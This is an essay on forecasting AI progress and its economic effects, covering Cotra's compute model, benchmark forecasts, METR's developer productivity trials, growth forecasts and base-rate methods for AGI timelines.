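Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on programs that recognise pictures. In it, the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved about every sixteen months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra reduced this figure because she expected slower progress on broad abilities than on picture recognition, a narrow task that many researchers could work on directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggests the opposite, because matching AlexNet was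 an easy goal on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and measured progress on hard tasks can be ten times faster.

The size of the resulting error follows from a short formula. If computing power has to grow by some total factor (the gap), and grows by a constant factor each year, then:

years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly factor)

The yearly factor is growth in physical computing power multiplied by improvement in algorithms. The table uses a hypothetical gap of 10¹² (one trillion) and changes only the two yearly factors.

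| Yearly growth in physical computing power | Years with algorithms at 1.3 | Years with algorithms at 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 25 | 80 |
| 1.4 times | 46 | 19 | 27 |
| 3.6 times | 18 | 12 | 6 |

If physical computing power grows by 1.4 times a year, for example, Cotra's figure of 1.3 for algorithms gives ln(10¹²) / ln(1.4 × 1.3) = 27.6 / 0.60 = 46 years. Counting from 2020, the date is 2066 with her figure and 2039 with the later one. If physical computing power grows by 3.6 times a year, which is Epoch's estimate for recent growth, the same error moves the date by only six years, because hardware closes most of the gap. Spending can't keep growing at the rate this requires, since it would soon exceed the world's income. The estimate for algorithms therefore matters most to a forecaster who expects investment to slow.

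Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model, and she expected many of them to change her assumptions. A forecaster using a model like this should vary the least researched input first and see how far the forecast date moves.

Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late, but nobody can check the date yet, because the AI it describes has not arrived. Only the inputs can be checked against results so far. The 200% estimate could also prove too high for future systems, since it depends so heavily on the task. Superforecasters would have chosen even slower inputs than Cotra's. Hadshar reports that putting some of their tournament forecasts into Cotra's model lowers the chance that enough computing power will be available by 2050 from 46% to about 20%.

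Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and has kept finding that her forecasts underestimate AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, says that a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon was already clearly too conservative by early March. The post also describes a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. That prediction seemed at first to have failed too, but the case was less clear on inspection.

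### Other explanations for the low forecasts

The record would be misleading if people had forecast only the tests on which AI was about to improve. Researchers design benchmarks that current systems fail, because a test that every system passes measures nothing, and then they work hard to raise the scores. MATH started at 6.9%, so its score could hardly fall but could rise a lot. This explains why scores on new benchmarks rise quickly, but the forecasters knew the starting score and could have allowed for it. A commenter on Steinhardt's post gave the precedent of LAMBADA, an older language test on which scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Taking the outside view would have meant collecting many such cases before forecasting MATH.

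Steinhardt's evidence is also more credible because he chose his four benchmarks before anyone knew the results, and reported the one on which forecasters had expected too much. Choosing benchmarks afterwards would make it much easier to pick ones that suit a conclusion. Todd's article covers forecasts from several groups, but he decided which ones to discuss.

Systems can also score well because they have seen the answers. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16%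 of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything correctly might have scored about 84%. The forecasters who expected 88% in the survey that Epoch AI graded may have overestimated the quality of the test as much as the progress of AI.

Steinhardt's contest banned training on the test problems and using calculators. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run programs had reached 84.3% on MATH, but only results without a calculator counted, so the official figure for that June remained 69.6%. The Mathematical Olympiad is better protected against leaked answers because its organisers write new problems every year. Superforecasters gave the gold-medal result their lowest probability of the four, so leaked answers can't explain the whole pattern of underprediction.

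All these errors may have a single cause, which is a harder objection to answer. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and forecasters in both missed the same improvement in language models. The time horizon and the programming and mathematics scores then rose together as companies spent more on the same kind of system. Under the correction for correlated errors given earlier, a dozen errors with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones. The results are strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated this boom, but much weaker evidence that forecasters will underestimate whatever comes next. The Metaculus crowd's forecast for MATH in 2023 shows how quickly a group can switch from underpredicting to overpredicting.

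Believers can answer that forecasters had to predict the boom itself. Forecasters had several years to notice it, yet in spring 2026 most of the progress that the LEAP panel's experts expected by the end of the year arrived in less than three weeks. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats each miss as an unrelated accident. But the panel's question was also about one benchmark and one new model, so this miss adds less evidence than a separate trial would.

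Naam's objection that real work is messier than tests also applies to RE-Bench, which is meant to measure AI research. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are unusually tidy. Each gives the system quick feedback on whether it is improving, and few require it to do several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI early, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late.

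## How to detect overprediction of what AI will change in the world

A change in the world depends on customers, managers and regulators as well as on the AI system, whereas a test score depends only on the system and the test. Forecasters have often expected these people to act faster than they did. People who make public claims about AI tend not to distinguish between what it can do, how much it is used and what effect that use has.

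### Claims about radiologists, taxis, agents and code

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions with some help from AI models, marks this one as missed, citing a rise in the number of American radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

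That count is evidence against Hinton's advice, since a student who followed it would have avoided a field that was still short of staff in 2025. It doesn't show whether his prediction was right, because he said software would read scans better than radiologists, while the website's rule is based on whether radiologists had lost work to it by about 2021. Software could read scans more accurately than people without reducing the number of radiologists, who also perform procedures and advise other doctors. A fair test would have compared how accurately software and radiologists read the same scans in 2021.

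Elon Musk's claim about driverless cars is easier to grade. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. At the end of 2020 Tesla had none, and its cars still needed an attentive driver. Its rival Waymo opened a driverless taxi service that October, but only in part of Phoenix. In a passage from summer 2025 included in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus observes that Waymo's cars could drive around Menlo Park a decade earlier but had not yet driven through a winter in Buffalo.

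Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too. The claim that agents would join the workforce is defensible for programming. METR (2026) found that 349 technical workers surveyed between February and April 2026 had used coding agents for an average of seven months, so many must have started in 2025. The claim that agents would change what companies produce has much less support, and it is hard to check because "materially" doesn't specify an amount.

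Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. A picture caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" and stated that AI would write all code within a year. Amodei also didn't specify whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* takes the most charitable reading, that he meant his own company's code, and still doubts that the 90% claim was true seven months later.

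Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year after the speech. The blogger had expected to laugh at it but concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code by then, though he had no measurement. If he is right, Amodei's first deadline was about six months too early. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to eighteen in such cases. He derived this rule from the recent claims it fits, so it still needs testing on new ones.

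AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. It sets out to record "the loudest public predictions", so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

An experiment can measure what AI changes without relying on people's impressions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes one that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of the time.

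Before each coin flip, the programmers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. METR also described the study to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The table shows these forecasts as the minutes needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
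| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 |
| Measured | 119 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |

AI slowed the programmers down by 19%, but after months of using it they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. They were much better at forecasting how long tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they specifically misjudged how much AI helped.

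METR's screen recordings suggest where the extra time went. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it giving instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers knew them. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The estimate of the slowdown is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

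### How the follow-up changes the result

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out zero effect.

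METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the programmers left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made some programmers less willing to take part.

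Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Together they take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the programmer withholds the tenth task from a trial, the trial will show no saving.

The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he held back tasks that were important or daunting, and large open-ended ones that were hard to package. He also thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later, because the models were improving quickly. The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence that people misjudged the tools of early 2025, but it provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026.

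Surveys can't settle how much AI raises productivity either. Workers in METR's 2026 survey reported a median speed-up of three times, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a chart display their project doesn't really need. Looking back, the respondents put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial that spring found a slowdown. METR was able to inspect public work by two of the people who claimed gains of at least tenfold, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

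### Taking a demonstration for most of the work

People expect to finish their own projects sooner than they do, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students writing a thesis expected on average to finish in 34 days but took 56, and fewer than a third met their own forecast.

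This may help explain why company leaders name early dates for their own products. It doesn't explain the METR result, because someone who underestimates every task by the same proportion will still correctly compare the times with and without AI, and the outside experts weren't planning their own work.

A second habit is to assume that an early success means most of the work is done. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed this in the AI research of the 1960s, and Dreyfus, who later wrote a history of such errors, called it the first-step fallacy. He compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that one will eventually reach the sky. Marcus similarly says that the "last mile" in AI is always hard.

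A technology that works almost every time can still be far from reliable enough to use. Suppose a driverless car completes 99% of its trips without trouble, and a city requires 99.9999%. Going from 0% to 90% removes nine tenths of the failures, going from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the rest, and reaching the city's standard takes six such steps. If every step takes equally long, the car is only a third of the way there.

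But the later steps can also be quick. In the same 2025 passage, Marcus saw no evidence of AI outcompeting scientists and technologists except in menial work "like autocomplete for coding". Within months, coding agents were doing much more than that. A demonstration shows that the first step is possible, but not how long the remaining steps will take.

Brooks described a similar error in a 2017 essay on predicting AI. If a person can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the person also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether people can eat one. Such assumptions about people are usually right. A program that labelled photographs in 2017 could not answer either question. Today's language models can answer both, but it is still risky to infer a model's other abilities from its success at one task. A model that passes a bar exam may be unable to run a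 law office, even though a person who passes can usually learn to.

### The slowest step in a process

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it, and AI has sped up some of them much more than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

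| Measure | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The last stage is use. New apps have become more common in the large app stores since mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues checked four marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not gone up in any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that firms write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

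These figures also show why Amodei's 90% would be a poor measure of change even if it were correct. If a programmer's output rises to 17.3 times as many lines and AI writes all the extra ones, AI's share is 16.3/17.3, or 94%, but releases still rise by only 30%. With earlier tools, too, AI's share of code was much larger than the rise in output. More than a quarter of Google's new code came from AI by October 2024, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised programmers' code contributions by 3.6%.

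Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a formula that economists use when two inputs depend on each other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, A is the code that AI helps to produce, H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and Y is finished software:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the amount of code, A, while H stays the same raises Y to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises Y to 1.26, and an infinite amount would leave it there, because people can only review and release so much. A forecaster who looks only at how fast AI writes code will therefore expect far too large an increase in Y.

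### Amara's law

Many writers sum up this record by saying that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The saying is credited to Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a research group in California. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted an earlier version as a "modern maxim", that people overestimate what they can do in a year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

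A forecast could be too high at first and too low later if it assumes linear growth when the real growth is exponential. Suppose the share of firms using a technology starts at 1% and doubles every year, while a forecaster expects it to rise by ten percentage points a year. After three years the forecast is 31% and the real share is 8%. After six years the forecast is 61% and the real share is 64%.

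Nobody seems to have tested the law on a fair sample of technologies. It is hard to disprove because it sets no length for the short run. The examples are also biased in its favour, since people apply it to technologies that eventually mattered and forget those that disappointed in the long run too. A proper test would collect forecasts made on the same day for one, five and twenty years ahead, including forecasts for technologies that failed. For AI, the short-run half of the law has already been wrong about benchmark scores, which most forecasts underestimated.

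### Forecasts of growth and jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of its kind, separates beliefs about what AI will do from beliefs about how that will affect the economy. It surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, ranging from a capable assistant in the slow scenario to AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and matches their cost and reliability, in the rapid one.

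The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth in American output, averaged over five years. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
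| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the forecasts amount to essentially no acceleration if progress is slow, and 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points if it is moderate. The economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving slow progress 45% and rapid 13%.

So most respondents expect much better AI and a nearly normal economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did for electricity and personal computers, and they expect an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that only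 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement about how capable AI will be. Nearly all the variation comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy.

Forecasts range far beyond these medians. One of the superforecasters, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and expected growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, which would make the economy about 258 times as large. At the low end, Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with larger time savings, measured in experiments, and assumes that automation is profitable wherever it is possible. It estimates a productivity gain of 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year, about 26 times Acemoglu's figure.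 Most of these forecasts can't be checked before 2030, and the low ones could turn out to be underpredictions.

The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. In a study reviewed by Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may be the cause. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

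In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the economists forecast about 6% even with rapid progress. They do expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from its 2025 level of 62.6%. Their forecasts for 2050, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, are 59.2% with slow progress, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. AI would account for about half of the fall in the rapid case, or roughly ten million jobs.

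### Revenue and use have beaten forecasts

Some forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

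Most members of the panel Todd belongs to also underestimated how much AI would be used. They expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted, though, that AI would not have a large effect on total output or employment by now.

Revenue shows that customers expect a benefit, or want to find out whether there is one, but it doesn't measure how much they gain. Even if all $100 billion came from American customers, it would be about 0.3% of the country's yearly output of roughly $30 trillion. Revenue can therefore exceed every forecast for several years before it shows up in the growth figures.

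### A normal technology or a delayed jump

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because firms must reorganise, laws must adapt, and people are slow to trust machines where mistakes are dangerous. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but their largest gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and machines around electricity.

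*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this view is compatible with rapid progress in AI. The writer Richard Hanania thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him.

People who expect a jump reply that they would expect weak effects now too. In the formula for software, ten times as much code raises output by only 26% if human review stays the same. If AI then speeds up review tenfold as well, output rises tenfold. Each improvement seems to achieve little until the last slow step speeds up, and then the earlier gains take effect together. Factories had to wait for architects and builders, but AI might do much of the reorganising itself. Karger and colleagues cite models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth speeds up without a fixed limit.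 They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of such explosive growth by 2100 at about even if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it assumes that AI can speed up every slow step. Some steps may not get faster. A drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, a court hears cases in turn, and customers have limited time for new apps. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, show how much growth forecasts depend on the assumed amount of automation. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

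Both sides expected weak growth in 2026, so it can't be used to tell which is right. Some forecasts can't be tested with economic data at all. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as mainly expecting growth of 5% a year until machines suddenly kill everyone.

The gap between code written and software released would be more informative. Demirer and colleagues found that with autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so a smaller share of the gain in commits carried over to releases. If AI is about to remove the slow steps between the two, that share should start to grow. It should grow first in young firms organised around AI, which have no old routines to change. If those firms face the same delays as other firms, the obstacle lies with customers,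 regulators or the physical world, and better models alone won't remove it.

Karger and colleagues' conditional forecasts allow a larger test. If AI in 2030 matches their rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7% a year. A five-year average above 7% would favour those who expect a jump. Growth still below 4% after fifteen years of AI that capable would be strong evidence that AI spreads like earlier technologies. If AI never reaches the rapid scenario, the test doesn't apply, and the forecasters who expected AI that capable will have been wrong.

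## How to correct a forecast without overcorrecting

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated its effects in workplaces. Correcting for this by moving every capability earlier and every effect later assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. It is safer to start from how often comparable efforts succeed, add recent evidence with explicit weights, and consider past bias only at the end.

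The example throughout this section is whether, by the end of 2036, a computer program will be able to perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Davidson (2021) defines AGI this way in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. A real forecast would also name the tasks and the judges. The weights are illustrative, and another forecaster could choose different ones.

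### Start from a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the base rate of an event that has never happened. His rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

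AI research began at Dartmouth in 1956, so there have been 70 years without AGI. The chance of ten more years without it is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is far too optimistic here, because it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. He lets the forecaster choose a lower first-year chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next m years is then:

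chance of success = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or about 3%.

N depends on which cases seem similar to AGI. Davidson considers four reference classes, and the last column of the table applies the formula to his figures.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.3% to 8% |
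| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant class. He considers the first class the most relevant, although his evidence for it is a list of eleven successes that leaves out the fields that failed. The median time on that list is 75 years. He settles on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and says others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

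Even a rough base rate can expose overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the American claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of countries in the Middle East. The two reference classes give similar rates, and either rate should have made analysts ask what justified near certainty.

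The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems, the coming years will contain many trials, because that computation is growing quickly. The table shows Davidson's estimates, from the standpoint of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| Trial | Low first-year chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
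|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A researcher's year of work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson includes 2000 as a starting date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. Someone could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. With calendar years as trials, that start date gives an estimate of about 0.2% whatever the first-year chance, but it counts a Bronze Age year the same as a modern year of research. Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

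A critic quoted alongside *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because AGI research has no clear "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson admits that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these gave yearly chances within a factor of two of those from his constant-chance model. This answers part of the objection, but the first-year chance is still a matter of judgement.

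Seventy years of failure to build AGI are weaker evidence that it is far off than they seem. If the chance of success was 1/300 in the first year, those failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. If each calendar year counts as one trial, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% must have expected from the start that it would take about a thousand years.

The method deliberately ignores what AI can do. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly figures on researchers and computation, and the news that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. With today's systems, it could make them too low. The example continues with N = 100, the top of his range, which gives 5.6%.

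### Add a trend, with weights

Trends can predict AI progress well when they measure the right thing. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Chess ratings have no fixed maximum and measure exactly the ability that Russell and Norvig wanted to predict, but no comparable measure exists for human-level AI.

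METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks is a rough substitute. It was about 3.1 hours in May 2026. Suppose a forecaster takes a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, as a sign that AGI may be close. That is 9.3 doublings away. The forecaster considers three rates of progress, the middle one implied by Todd's forecast.

| Time to double | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 at this rate |
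|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | September 2028 | 15% | 70% |
| 4 months | June 2029 | 60% | 50% |
| 14 months | Spring 2037 | 25% | 10% |

The chances in the last column are well below 100% because software tasks with clear answers are only one kind of cognitive work. The trend as a whole gives:

0.15 × 70% + 0.60 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 43%

Averaging the dates instead would give about 2031, but the horizon doesn't reach 2,000 hours that year in any of the three cases. Keeping the cases separate also lets the forecaster reweight them as evidence arrives.

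The forecaster may doubt that the time horizon is useful for predicting AGI. If there is a 60% chance that it is, and the base rate applies otherwise, the estimate is 0.6 × 43% + 0.4 × 5.6%, or about 28%.

Converting the probabilities to odds provides a check on this jump. A chance of 5.6% means odds of about 1 to 17, and 28% means odds of about 1 to 2.6, so the odds have risen six- to sevenfold. This increase is justified only if recent progress is six to seven times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. A forecaster who can't defend that ratio should give the trend less weight.

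The effect of AGI needs a separate estimate from its arrival. Suppose the question is whether world output will grow by more than 10% in each of two consecutive years by the end of 2036. The forecaster might give this a 15% chance if AGI arrives in time, because it may have little time to spread, and a 1% chance otherwise. With a 28% chance of AGI arriving in time, the overall probability is 0.28 × 15% + 0.72 × 1%, or about 5%. Someone who treated AGI and explosive growth as one event would have given both a 28% chance.

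### Widen the range before moving it

Past errors are a more reliable guide to how wide a range should be than to which way it should move. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges have contained the result only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range must extend 1.28 standard deviations on each side to contain 80% of results, but only 0.67 to contain 50%. So the ranges should have been about 1.9 times as wide (1.28/0.67), and a ten-year range of dates should become nineteen years.

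For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster can widen the range by moving weight from the middle case to both outer cases. The table shows the effect of taking 20 percentage points from the middle case for the time horizon.

| Where the 20 points go | Chance from the trend | Chance including the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in the middle | 43% | 28% |
| Ten to each outer case | 41% | 27% |
| All to the slow case | 35% | 23% |
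| All to the fast case | 47% | 30% |

Widening hardly changes the answer here, but it allows for a very fast or very slow trend. The last two rows correct for a bias, which requires evidence that the next error will be in the same direction as past ones.

A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests reporting "belief" and "plausibility" instead. If a die has a star on one side and possibly on three others, the belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. In the AGI example, the forecaster could report 6% if the time horizon is irrelevant and 41% if it is a good guide. Readers would learn more from those two figures than from 27% alone.

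### Combine independent forecasts

The best evidence on improving forecasts comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran during the first two years. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The volunteers forecast 199 geopolitical outcomes.

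The table gives average Brier scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for both possible answers, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25 on a yes-or-no question.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
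| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* puts the overall advantage of teams at about 10%. The superforecasters' score was half that of untrained individuals, but they were the top 2% from the first year, so talent and teamwork both contributed. Their scores did not move toward the average in the second year, as they should have if luck alone explained them.

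The training took less than an hour. It taught people to use comparison classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Chang and colleagues found that the training improved scores by 6% to 12% over all four years. Forecasters who said they had used a comparison class were more accurate, though they may have used one on easier questions. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself.

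These results may not carry over to AGI. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and a ten-year forecast covers about 36 times as long. The volunteers could also look up similar elections and conflicts, but AGI forecasters have no past arrival of AGI to look up.

Averaging forecasts helps because independent errors partly cancel. Teams share information, but their members can also copy one another's mistakes. Forecasters can get some of the benefits of both independence and shared information by writing down their own number before they see anyone else's, and then comparing reasons. In the example, if four other people independently answer 6%, 12%, 20% and 45%, the average including the forecaster's own 27% is 22%.

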